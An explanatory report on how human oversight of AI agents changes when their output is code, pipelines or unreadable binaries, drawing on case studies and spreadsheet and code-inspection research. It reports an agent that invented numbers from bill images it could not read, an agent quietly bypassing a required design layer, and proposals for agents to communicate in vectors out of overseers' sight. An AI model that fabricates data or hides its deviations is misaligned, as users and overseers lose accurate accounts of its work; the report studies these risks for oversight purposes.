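# Human oversight when AI agents' work is no longer written for people to read

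## What people use readable work for

Human oversight of AI agents is the practice of checking, correcting and answering for work that people have handed over to AI systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run programs or edit files. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent that writes software as a language model running in a loop. The model reads and changes files, runs commands, takes in the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. People supervise these steps far less closely than they supervised earlier AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They mostly see the work product, which is whatever the agent hands over at the end.

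People have usually checked delegated work by reading it. This suits human-facing products, such as memos and spreadsheets, which exist for people to read and use directly, better than the machine-native products that agents increasingly deliver. Machine-native products, such as programs and data pipelines, exist for machines to run, whether or not a person could read them with effort. How much people lose when they stop reading depends on why they were reading.

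### One revenue report, made two ways

Suppose a company wants a revenue figure every month. Its rule is to add up the month's sales and subtract the refunds it paid that month, including refunds on sales from earlier months.

In the spreadsheet version, one sheet lists every sale, another lists every refund, and a summary cell subtracts total refunds from total sales. For March the cell shows $403,000. A manager who doubts the figure can click on the cell to read its formula, then trace it back to the list of sales in a few more clicks. Microsoft's *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* explains that Excel's Trace Precedents command draws arrows to the cells that feed a formula directly, and that another click marks the level behind those. If the formula adds up rows 2 to 640 but the list runs to row 655, the manager can see that fifteen sales are missing and correct the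 formula.

Managers also check spreadsheets without opening the formulas. Nardi and Miller (1990), in *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development*, interviewed a company controller about her annual budget. She checked it for "reasonableness" by looking at the bottom line, then for odd swings from month to month. One month had low sales and high expenses, but she knew that the industry's big trade show fell then, so she accepted the figures. Her manager took the same file, adjusted some of the numbers and added a page that compared the budget with the current year's estimate. Much of this checking drew on knowledge of the business that was not in the file.

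A spreadsheet's cells display results, and a reader has to look for the formulas behind them. *Agents can't check their own work*, an essay that starts from a financial model built by an agent, points out that anyone who inspects every formula might as well have built the model themselves.

In the other version, the company has a data pipeline, a program that collects data from one place, changes it and delivers it to another. It runs automatically on the first night of each month. Google Cloud's *Migrate data pipelines* calls this a batch pipeline because it processes data collected over a period. Following the common "extract, transform, load" pattern, the pipeline copies the month's sales and refunds from the sales system, applies the revenue rule, and writes one row to a table in a database, where other programs can read it. The row contains two entries, March and 403,000.

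The manager can still compare the row with February, last March or the bank deposits, as Laura did. But the manager can't click on the number to see a formula. The rule is in the program's code, and the sales are in another system, where staff may have corrected some of them since the run. The manager could check twenty sales by hand, but agreement on those would be weak evidence about the rest. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading 3*, a course text on testing, explains why. A manufacturer can test 1% of its hard drives and estimate the defect rate of the whole lot, but software may handle a broad range of inputs correctly and then fail abruptly at a single one. The pipeline might process every sale correctly except those from the last hour of March, which a time-zone setting moves into April.

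None of this makes the pipeline a worse way to produce the figure. It applies the same rule every month, nobody can accidentally overwrite a formula, and the company can add automatic checks.

### Software terms, for the same example

The pipeline's code is text in a programming language, and all the code for a product is its codebase. Suppose the company starts selling in euros and asks an agent to extend the pipeline.

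The request should begin with a specification, which states what the work must do but not how. For example, "Convert each euro sale to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the sale" leaves the agent free to decide where to get the rates and how to store them.

The agent edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a reviewer can see a description, a discussion, the results of automatic checks, and the "diff", which shows the lines that changed. The change doesn't enter the main codebase until someone merges it.

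Code review comes before that, when someone other than the author examines the change. Google describes the usual process in a published chapter on its engineering practice. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises the change, and they repeat this until the reviewer marks it "looks good to me".

A test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. Bender's *Testing Overview* gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and checks that the result is −3. For the pipeline, a test might supply one sale of 100 euros, on a day when a euro cost $1.10, and check that the result is $110. Bender also warns that executing a line of code is different from verifying that it worked. A test could run the whole euro conversion without checking the resulting amount.

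Finally, NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. The pipeline might add a few lines to its log on every run: started at 02:00, read 654 sales, wrote one row. The manager could learn from these lines that the March run finished, but not whether it used the right exchange rates, unless someone had arranged to record the rates too. An audit trail is a more deliberate record of the same kind, which an organisation keeps so that it can reconstruct who or what did which action, and when.

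### Four uses of reading

The most obvious use is finding errors. Someone reading the spreadsheet notices that the formula stops at row 640, and someone reading the pipeline's code notices that it fetches sales in batches of 500 but stops after the first. Unlike tests, readers can notice a mistake that nobody thought to test for, though how often they do so would have to be measured.

People also read work so that they can change it later. If the company starts selling annual subscriptions and wants to spread each payment over twelve months, someone has to know where the revenue rule is and what else depends on it. Google's chapter treats helping other engineers understand a change as a more important benefit of review than checking correctness, because they will read the code many more times than anyone writes it. Review also spreads this understanding through the team. *3100 Opinions on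 Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, training newcomers and team awareness among the purposes of review.

Deciding whether to approve the work is a separate task, and a person can do it well or badly with very little reading. Google divides approval of a code change into three parts. One engineer confirms that the code makes sense and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase must also agree that the change belongs there, considering, for example, whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Someone trained in the programming language checks the style. One person often does all three. The manager who releases the revenue figure to the board is like the owner, and may reasonably rely on somebody else's reading.

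An approval is poor evidence that the reviewer understood the work, because the record is the same whether they traced every line or glanced at the title. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) argues that the stored approval on a pull request shows that someone with authority acted, but not what that person understood.

That matters most when people read the work afterwards to assign responsibility. Farrag and Saber begin with a simple case in which an agent writes a change and opens a pull request, a developer reads the diff, approves it and merges it, and the change later fails in use. Assigning responsibility then means working out who should have caught the fault and what record exists of whether anyone tried. The pipeline may serve this purpose better than the spreadsheet. Colleagues pass a spreadsheet around and edit it directly, as Laura and her manager did, and unless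 someone keeps the old versions, nobody can tell who changed a formula. A codebase normally comes with a history of changes. Google counts that history among the benefits of review because an engineer can find out when a pattern entered the code and look up the review that approved it.

Someone who reads a document can serve all four purposes at once, so the purposes are easy to treat as one. A substitute for reading does not necessarily serve them all. A test can expose an error without teaching anyone how the pipeline works, and a complete log can show who merged a change even if no one understood it.

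Monperrus argues that little would be lost if routine human code review ended. He lists the accepted goals of review as finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of the code, and argues that agents can now serve all of them more cheaply than human reviewers. The argument is most direct for defects and style, where an agent simply replaces a human reviewer. For knowledge transfer, he proposes that agents write explanations and summaries when a change goes in. People would then read an account of the code instead of the code itself, and their understanding could be no better than that account. Monperrus concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations through which unwritten knowledge passes. He would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

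### Readable and checkable

A work product is readable if a competent person can understand it in the time available. It is checkable if there is a reliable way to find out whether it is right, with or without reading it. A moderately sized spreadsheet is both, but a work product can have either property without the other.

A manager can understand a memo and still have no reliable way to find out whether it is true. For example, a one-page memo might say in plain sentences that March revenue rose because customers bought early to avoid a price increase in April. The sales records show dates and amounts but don't show why customers bought, and nobody can run March again without the price announcement. The company could ask its customers, but would only get their recollections.

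A program might search for weeks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is a given 250-digit number. A full record of the search would be too long for anyone to read. But once the program returns two numbers, any computer can multiply them and compare the product with the original in a fraction of a second. The person who runs this check does not need to understand the search or trust the program.

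Little office work can be checked as easily as a claim that two numbers multiply to a third, because a check needs an exact statement of what counts as right. Nobody can check that "March revenue is correct" until someone decides whether a refund counts against the month of the refund or the month of the sale. *Agents can't check their own work* attributes most of the difficulty to this need for a specification. When a designer drew detailed screens in advance, the drawings doubled as a checklist for the finished software. When someone types a loose description and gets a working program back in minutes, the agent has made dozens of decisions that nobody specified, and there is nothing to check them against. The essay adds that people used to discover what they wanted by doing the work, since building a financial model cell by cell forced them to face their own assumptions. On this view,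 people who hand the task to an agent lose a chance to work out the specification as well as a chance to read the result.

### How work becomes unreadable

The most obvious reason work becomes unreadable is its quantity. A manager who can read twenty formulas in a morning cannot read twenty thousand, even if each is just as simple. Because readability depends on the time available, the same code may be readable when one colleague submits it over a month but unreadable when several agents submit it in a morning. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, describes this as a paradox for reviewers, in which agents produce code faster but people cannot examine it any faster, so careful supervision declines into rubber-stamping. The worry is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI has a codebase in which people wrote none of the code.

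Work may also be too unfamiliar for its reader to understand. A finance manager who has never programmed might not understand the pipeline's code even if it fit on two pages. A programmer could follow every line and still miss that the refund rule breaks the company's accounting policy. Extra hours help only if the reader uses them to learn the subject or to find a second reader who knows what the first doesn't.

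Hidden state is harder to spot because the page looks complete. State is the stored information that a program's result depends on when it runs. The pipeline's code may multiply by the day's exchange rate, for example, but take that rate from a table that another team maintains. A reader can understand every line and still not know why March came to 403,000. Spreadsheets have a mild form of the same problem. Excel's tracing arrows cannot follow a formula into a closed workbook, and Microsoft lists PivotTable reports (summary tables that Excel generates) and named constants among the other items they cannot trace.

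When an agent makes a change, the reviewer may also be unable to see the plan behind it. *Beyond the 'Diff'* gives the example of a web application whose design rules require all database access to go through one dedicated layer. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster. The agent adds a cache of recent results and fills it by querying the database directly, bypassing the required layer. The new code passes the existing tests, and the catalogue gets faster. The diff shows one new query and a line that imports other code, which look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't have the design rule in mind. The paper proposes recording the agent's intermediate steps and comparing them with the design rules, so that a reviewer can see where the agent broke them. This would help when the recorded steps reflect what the agent was doing, but it gives the reviewer more to read.

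The last obstacle is notation. Programmers write source code in words and symbols that people can learn, and a tool called a compiler turns it into numeric instructions for the processor. Hardly anyone reads those instructions, and this is rarely a concern because people can read the source instead. *From Code Generation to Application Generation, Part 3* (2026), a programmer's blog post, argues that code is text because people had to write, read and review it. Agents produce text today because they learned from text, and the post suggests that they may not always do so. This is speculation, and the agents in use now still write ordinary programming languages. If they stopped, a company that wanted to read its revenue rule would have no source code to read and would depend on a translation.

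## Why agents turn from documents to code and pipelines

An agent asked for March revenue could fill in a spreadsheet cell by cell, as a person would, or write a program that computes the figure. The program has several practical advantages, most of which don't depend on anyone being able to read it.

### What an agent gains by writing code

An agent can run a program and use the result to correct its own work. If a pipeline refers to a column that doesn't exist, it stops with an error message, and the agent can fix the code and try again without waiting for anyone. The agent gets no such signal when it writes a memo that gives the wrong reason for a rise in revenue.

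An agent gets much better feedback when it can compare its work with an older program. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on that guides Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through rewriting old software. The agent works out rules for what the old program does. Once the user approves a plan, it writes the new version and runs both on identical inputs. It also plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. The programmer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a much larger case, in which AI wrote a million lines of code to move a program from one language to another. The result now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix rejects the complaint that this was easy because the original supplied the right answers, but he also treats a way to verify the results as a condition of success, and few memos come with one.

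A program can also do the same job again next month. In Clay Tech's *Claude Code cleared a month of automation dread in half a day* (2026), an engineer describes collecting receipts and statements from nearly 20 services every month. The engineer had long known how to automate the chore but kept putting it off. With Claude Code, setting up the scripts took about half a day, though a person still handles the logins. When code takes so little time to write, many small jobs like this become worth automating. OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo makes a similar point in *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, an interview with Aakash, where he says that companies organised software engineering around code being the most expensive thing to produce.

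Asking the agent to redo the task each month would be less predictable than running a script. An agent that builds the same feature five times will probably produce five different solutions, according to Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026), an essay by the software engineer Valentina Servile. A script keeps one solution, so the same input always gives the same answer. It also repeats any mistake, so a pipeline with the wrong time-zone setting will misplace an hour of sales every month.

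Code can also handle more data. An Excel worksheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows, while a program can read a database of any size in pieces. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) points out that even with 10,000 entries, a program is faster and less prone to error than a person editing them by hand.

The last pressure comes from what information the agent can reach. An agent has no access to the company's refund policy if the policy exists only in an accountant's head. ITPro's *How AI is reshaping the role of spreadsheets in accounting* says that spreadsheets often contain hidden formulas and manual overrides, lack documentation, and are kept in email threads or on individual computers. Its writer runs a company that turns spreadsheets into web applications, and so has a commercial interest in this criticism. But it fits the budget that Nardi and Miller studied, which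 didn't record the trade show that explained a bad month. A codebase can also lack such context, but it is normally kept in one shared place with a history of changes, and a team can put its explanations next to the code.

### How far the shift has gone

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring this preference for code. They set 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded 64 attempts by agents and 48 by hired workers, three per task. The agents used programs at a rate of 93.8%, even for visual work such as designing a logo. The workers used various graphical tools, such as Excel and PowerPoint. Although their tools differed, the two groups mostly followed the same broad steps.

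This figure describes how agents work rather than what they hand over. In one task, an agent had to extract data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and wrote a program that put them in an Excel file. The agents tested were 2025 models, and their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current ones fail. But the case shows that a file produced entirely by code can look like ordinary office work.

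Wang and colleagues also noticed that people who build something by clicking and typing check it as they go, because each step appears on the screen. When a program produces the output, they have to stop and check it separately. People who handed whole tasks to AI tools took 17.7% longer than those who worked without AI, partly because of checking and debugging. Judging by the study's percentages, however, the 17.7% figure rests on about three of the 48 recordings.

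Nobody appears to have measured how much delegated office work now comes back as code, or how much of that work people used to receive as documents. The evidence for a shift from documents to code is individual cases and advice to companies.

### OpenAI's codebase without human-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a case. In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started with an empty repository (the store that holds a codebase and its history) and a rule that people would write none of the code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the application, its tests, the documentation, and the scripts that manage the repository. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, the product was itself a data analysis agent.

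After five months the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers had steered Codex through roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and the pace increased as the team grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, although no team built the product by hand for comparison.

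A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. An engineer responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day would have had more than 2,000 new lines to read daily, before counting lines that Codex later rewrote or deleted. The team didn't try to read them all. An engineer would describe a task, and Codex would make the change, review it, ask other agents to review it, and revise until those agents were satisfied. People could review pull requests but did not have to. (The software company StrongDM goes further and forbids human review.) Few checks could block a merge, because the team reasoned that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting would hold up too much work. Lopopolo concedes that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible for a team that produced code more slowly.

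The team arranged everything else around what Codex could find and use. Lopopolo describes the repository as "optimized first for Codex's legibility" and says that whatever the agent can't access while running effectively doesn't exist for it. When the engineers settled a design question in a chat thread, someone had to add the decision to the repository. At first they put all their guidance in one big instruction file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a map to a folder of design documents, plans and records of decisions.

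They also enabled Codex to do much of the testing, because people had too little time for it. Codex could start its own copy of the application, click through it and search its logs. To fix a reported bug, it could record a video of the failure, change the code, and record another video showing that the failure was gone.

The code still deteriorated. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose fixes. Automatic checks also enforced the overall design, which allowed each part of the program to depend only on certain other parts.

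Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the design of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years, or how the arrangement will change as models improve. The team is still working out where human judgment helps most. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that other teams could get the same results without a similar investment in tools.

*Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), an early response from an engineer at Thoughtworks, raises a more immediate problem. Most of the measures help keep the code maintainable, but Böckeler finds little about verifying that the product does what it should. The bug videos partly address this, but Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users or how serious they were. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. The experiment shows that a small team can build and run a large product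 while reading very little of the code. It didn't compare unread code with code that people review, so it can't show whether unread code has more faults.

### Finance teams write scripts, and agents move into Excel

Finance teams have a strong reason to want repeatable calculations, because their figures end up in audited accounts. The consultancy BCG advises them to use coding agents to move selected calculations from spreadsheets into code. One of its examples is intercompany accounting. When one subsidiary sells to another, the sale appears in both sets of books, and accountants must match and cancel the two entries before reporting the group's results. A coding agent can write a script that matches entries by amount and trading partner, then lists the mismatches in order of size.

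Analysts save hours this way because they no longer look through the entries that match. For the same reason, they are unlikely to notice if the script has paired two unrelated entries for the same amount, an error that would not appear on the list of mismatches.

BCG recommends that companies use the new scripts only for analysis and finding anomalies, and keep the processes that produce their reported results in their main accounting systems. Many finance departments already have "shadow Excel", spreadsheets that staff depend on but nobody officially owns. BCG warns that these could give way to "shadow code", which is harder to notice until something breaks. BCG gives no figures for how many finance teams have made the change.

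Meanwhile, AI companies have been putting agents into Excel. In June, Tech Times' *Claude Now Works Inside Excel* (2026) reported that Microsoft had added Anthropic's Claude to Excel's Agent Mode, and put the number of Excel users at 750 million. Later that month, Microsoft gave its own assistant, Copilot, reusable skills, connections to financial data and features for tracing its work (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot can now handle more of your finance work in Excel*). Elon Musk's AI company released an Excel plug-in in July (Hale, 2026, *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*).

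Weak models may have held this trend back. *Copilot dans Excel* (Grumiaux, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, conceded in December that models had not been good enough for complex work in Excel. Companies had been paying for Copilot since November 2023. If models can now do that work, agents have one less reason to avoid spreadsheets, but code still has its other advantages.

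The two trends are compatible, since an agent can calculate in a program and deliver the results in a workbook. If the agent wrote formulas in the cells, the manager can trace the March figure back to the sales. But if it calculated the figure elsewhere and pasted in $403,000, the workbook only displays a pipeline's output, and the manager has no formulas to trace.

### Proposals to drop source code

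Musk predicts that AI will soon skip source code, the only kind of code described so far. In remarks that NDTV quotes, he said that perhaps by the end of 2026 people wouldn't bother with coding, because "The AI just creates the binary directly". A binary is the file of processor instructions that a compiler normally produces, and Musk expects AI to write more efficient binaries than any compiler can. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk* (2026) reported the remarks in June. In August he repeated that the next step was to abandon source code, according to a Chinese news flash, 新浪财经's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026).

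engrlog (2026), in *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, sets out the engineers' objections. The first is cost. The software founder Glauber Costa observes that compilers already turn source code into binaries using ordinary computing time, which is much cheaper than having a language model generate the same instructions. The second is exactness. A compiler follows fixed rules and points to the line where it finds a mistake. A language model offers no such guarantee, and one wrong byte in a binary can crash the program or silently corrupt its data.

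The remaining objections concern how people use source code. Programmers read it to see what changed between two versions, review the changes, and look for faults and security holes. They can also compile the same source for different kinds of processor, whereas an AI that wrote binaries would need to produce a new one for each.

engrlog asserts that language models can't produce correct binaries, but claims of that kind have quickly become outdated. llmtobinary's *an AI writes the machine code* presents a small demonstration in which an AI writes programs byte by byte, with no source code. The programs run on a virtual chip that its makers designed for AI to program, so the demonstration doesn't show that AI can write commercial software for ordinary processors this way. engrlog also says that engineers would have no way to verify a binary, but they could still run it on known inputs and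 check the results. However, they could no longer read the refund rule, so they would lose the chance to notice an error that no test covers.

Costa makes another argument, which holds even if models become very good. An AI that produced better binaries than today's compilers could write a better compiler and use it from then on. Every later program would benefit with little extra work, and people would keep their source code.

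In early December, with less than four weeks to go before Musk's deadline, coding agents still normally write source code.

Source code could also survive but become very hard to read. Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, predicts this in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). Shavit accepts that AI-written code still has tidy names and sensible modules, because models learned from code that people wrote. The essay draws a comparison with chess and Go, where programs first imitated people, then trained by playing against themselves and found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. As models train to make code work well instead of imitating programmers, Shavit expects them to find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly". People would study such programs from the outside, by testing them, much as scientists study natural objects, and would ask the AI that wrote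 them to make any changes.

The comparison with chess works best for tasks with a fixed goal, such as sorting a list as fast as possible, because chess has the same winning condition in every game. A company, however, changes its mind about what its revenue report should include. Training for speed alone might well produce unreadable code, but also rewarding code that is easy to change later might prevent that. Shavit gives no measurements showing that code is becoming less readable, so this is also a forecast.

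### Agents that exchange numbers instead of words

Agents may also stop sending each other messages that people can read. Suppose one agent collects the company's sales data and another applies the revenue rule. The first might tell the second in English that it dated refunds by the day of payment. A person who later investigates a wrong total can read that message.

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) question whether agents should use human language with each other. A language model processes text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and has to turn them into words before another agent can read its message. Zhou and colleagues argue that this conversion loses information, and that the agents' behaviour can drift as a result. They suggest building models that communicate in a structured form from the start. Agents could also avoid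 the conversion by passing vectors directly, but the investigator would then find only numbers in the record.

The paper is a proposal, not a description of a system that companies use. It acknowledges that most agent systems rely on natural language, which helps people oversee them. For that reason, other researchers want developers to keep models' reasoning in human language.

### Whether structure that suits agents also suits people

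If agents work best with code that people also find clear, people might lose less from the shift to code than these forecasts suggest. Thoughtworks makes this case from Servile's experience of maintaining software with agents. Models learned from programs that people had divided into parts with meaningful names, so they rely on those divisions and names too. Servile has seen them make more wrong assumptions in tangled code and use more computing to find their way around it, which raises the team's bill. This is one engineer's experience, and Servile, a programmer, admits to having a stake in arguing that programmers are still necessary. But Böckeler also thinks that "what's good for humans is good for AI".

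OpenAI's repository gives some support to the idea that choices made for an agent can also help people. The team chose well-established "boring" technology because Codex handled it more reliably, kept dependencies within strict limits, and wrote down decisions that might otherwise have stayed in someone's memory. All of this would help a new engineer, as well as an investigator trying to find out why the program works as it does.

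The agent's needs differ from the reader's in other ways. The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public software library instead of using the library, because the agent could then inspect and change all the code. A programmer who already knows the library has to learn the replacement. Lopopolo also accepts code that doesn't match human stylistic preferences, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to future runs of the agent. Neither Lopopolo nor Servile reports a test in which people and agents made the same change to a tidy and a tangled version of one program, which would show how far the needs of people and agents overlap.

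They also disagree about who has to keep the structure clear. Servile expects agents to let a codebase decay unless people regularly review and reshape it, and doubts that written specifications can replace this work. Servile thinks a specification precise enough to settle every design question would amount to a program in a worse language. OpenAI's team saw the decay too, but had agents do most of the cleanup. This worked for five months, but Servile is mainly worried about the second year.

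Good structure also does little to help people keep up with the volume of changes. It can help an engineer find the refund rule in a million lines of code and understand the code around it, but it doesn't give the engineer time to read the other changes that agents merged that day.

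## How many errors people find in spreadsheets and code they can read

Since the 1970s, researchers have been measuring how well people check work by reading it. They usually report a detection rate, the share of the errors present that a checker finds. This requires knowing every error in advance, so most researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet or program and count how many the participants find. The spreadsheets and programs in these experiments were short and participants had time to go through all of them, so conditions were better than in most everyday checking.

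### Experiments with spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total inspected spreadsheets. On average, they found 60% of the errors.

Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, also compares 14 experiments in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone and made errors in 3.9% of cells. Even a lower error rate matters, because one wrong formula can spoil every figure that depends on it. If each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 100 formulas are all correct is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Inspectors, most of them from commercial auditing firms, spent days on each of 85 working spreadsheets and found errors in 94% of them.

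The 60% average hides large differences between one error and another. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe an experiment by Warren Anderson with 65 people who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years. They found 37% of the errors he had planted. Anderson also ran 11 checking programs on the same spreadsheet and gave each program full, partial or no credit for each error. Some of his results were:

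| Planted error | People who found it | Average score of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula calculates in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Formula covers only part of a range | 52% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number entered as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

Going by these figures, a reader has about an even chance of noticing that a revenue formula stops at row 640 when the list runs to row 655. 94% of Anderson's participants missed the error in a lookup formula, the kind an accountant might use to fetch the day's exchange rate from another sheet.

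In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) roughly estimates that people find 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as a forgotten cost. Anderson's results fit this poorly, since his participants found fewer typing errors than missing variables. But omitting a variable from a formula is different from omitting a cost from the whole model. A reader can compare the formula with the cells around it, whereas if the builder forgot that the company pays refunds at all, there is no cell to check.

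Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones people make by accident. To test this, Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets in which students had projected two years of income for an imaginary company. The problem had a single correct solution, so the researchers could identify every mistake, and 44 of the spreadsheets contained a total of 97 errors. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained errors. They found 54 of the errors, or 56%, which is close to the results with planted errors.

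Most of the 97 errors were planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything. Readers found 48% of those and 69% of the errors in which the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly.

Two inspection programs, Excel's error checker and Spreadsheet Professional, did far worse. Five students who already knew where the 97 errors were ran both programs and judged whether each error received a useful warning. Out of 970 judgments, only five were that the warning was useful, and all five came from the same student. A formula that carries out the wrong plan can look consistent, and the programs had no information about the plan.

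This result probably makes such software look worse than it is, because Aurigemma and Panko didn't test the features that map a spreadsheet's structure. Powell, Baker and Lawson used those features on 50 working spreadsheets, and software led them to about 80% of the errors they found. However, they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and couldn't count the errors that both they and the software missed.

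All these people went through the spreadsheets cell by cell. Managers more often check whether the results look reasonable, as the controller in Nardi and Miller's study did with her budget. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) calls this a good way to begin, but finds no evidence that it removes a substantial share of errors or catches the most serious ones. A manager who compares March revenue with February's would probably notice a missing zero, but if 15 of 654 sales were missing, the lower total could easily pass as an ordinary slow month.

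### Why the figures for code disagree

Panko says in his 2016 review that one person inspecting code finds 20% to 40% of the errors, but in 2008 he put the figure at 40% to 60%. He supports the lower range with a list of experiments from 1978 to 1997, and the higher one with a website where he collected research on human error. The experiments' results vary enough to produce either range.

The lowest result comes from an experiment that Johnson and Tjahjono published in 1997. According to Panko, people working alone in that experiment found 23% of the planted errors.

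Panko also cites Myers's 1978 experiment, *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*. Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a program of only 63 statements, with 15 known faults. On average they found about a third of the faults, according to Lott and Rombach's *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (1996). This average includes people who tested the program as well as people who read it, and the readers worked in teams of three, so it is weak evidence of how many faults one person finds just by reading.

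Lone readers did much better in Basili and Selby (1985), *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*. The main results come from 32 professional programmers at NASA and a contractor. Each checked three short programs, one by reading and two by different kinds of testing. When reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did, used this to describe what the whole program did, and compared that description with the specification. They found 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading than by testing, in about the same time. Lott and Rombach put the average share of faults found across all three methods at about 50%, which implies roughly 61% for reading and 45% for testing. Basili and Selby considered this a worst case for the readers because the code had no comments.

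Several differences between the experiments help to explain the gap between 23% and 61%. One is the reading method, because someone who has to write down what every part of a program does can't skim it. Another is the list of faults. Basili and Selby reused Myers's program but left out some of the more controversial faults, so their version had nine instead of 15. Leaving out disputed faults can raise the detection rate even if nobody reads any better.

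The share of faults people find also depends on the program and the reader. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment found a larger share of the faults in a set of list-handling routines than in a program that maintained a database. In an earlier experiment by Hetzel, the best participants found two to three times as many faults as the worst, and reading was less effective than testing. Panko's two ranges are therefore best understood as summaries of different mixtures of programs, faults and people. A careful reader working alone on a short program might find between a quarter and three fifths of the errors.

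People are also better at judging how much they have missed after some kinds of checking than after others. When Basili and Selby asked the professionals to estimate what share of the faults they had found, the estimates matched the results fairly well after reading the code (a correlation of 0.79), but showed no correlation after tests based on the specification. Testers also noticed only 70% of the faults that their tests made visible in the program's output.

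### What a second and third reader add

Because one reader misses many errors, formal inspection uses several readers. In the method that Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, the team first goes through the code line by line to understand its purpose. Each inspector then searches for errors alone, and the team combines the findings. Panko recommends inspecting about 100 lines an hour, for about an hour at a time, because people find fewer errors when they go faster or continue longer.

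A simple formula predicts how much extra readers should help. Suppose each reader has probability p of finding an error, and whether one reader finds it has no bearing on whether another does. One reader misses the error with probability 1 − p, and n readers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If three readers each have a 60% chance of finding an error, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. Actual groups do worse, and *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) puts the detection rate of group code inspection at about 80%.

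In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, so the formula predicts that groups would find 95%. The groups found 83%. Out of 160 chances to find an error, they missed about 27 instead of the predicted eight.

The meetings can't explain this gap. Only one group lost an error that a member had already found, so nearly all of the errors that groups missed were ones that all three members had missed alone. No group found an error that all three members had missed, so the meetings only combined what people had found alone.

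Readers who work independently will still tend to miss the same errors whenever some errors are harder than others for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reader finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader finds 30%. Each reader still finds 60% of all the errors. Three readers working independently will find 99.9% of the easy errors but only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall. The formula predicted 94% because it used the same 60% chance of discovery for every error.

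Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment shows a similar shortfall. Individuals found 23% of the errors, so the formula predicts that a team of three would find 54%, but the average team found 44%. The best team found 63%.

Panko found that extra readers help most with difficult errors, but a very difficult error needs many readers. If each person has a 6% chance of noticing a faulty lookup formula, as in Anderson's experiment, three people have a 17% chance between them. Raising that to 90% would take 38 people. And if everyone in the finance department misunderstands the refund policy in the same way, none of them will notice the resulting error, however many check the spreadsheet.

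Adding a checker with different weaknesses may be more useful. Only 15% of Anderson's participants noticed the number entered as text, but the checking programs scored 82% on it. People did much better than the programs at noticing calculations in the wrong order. The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers, which may miss the same errors if they were trained on similar data.

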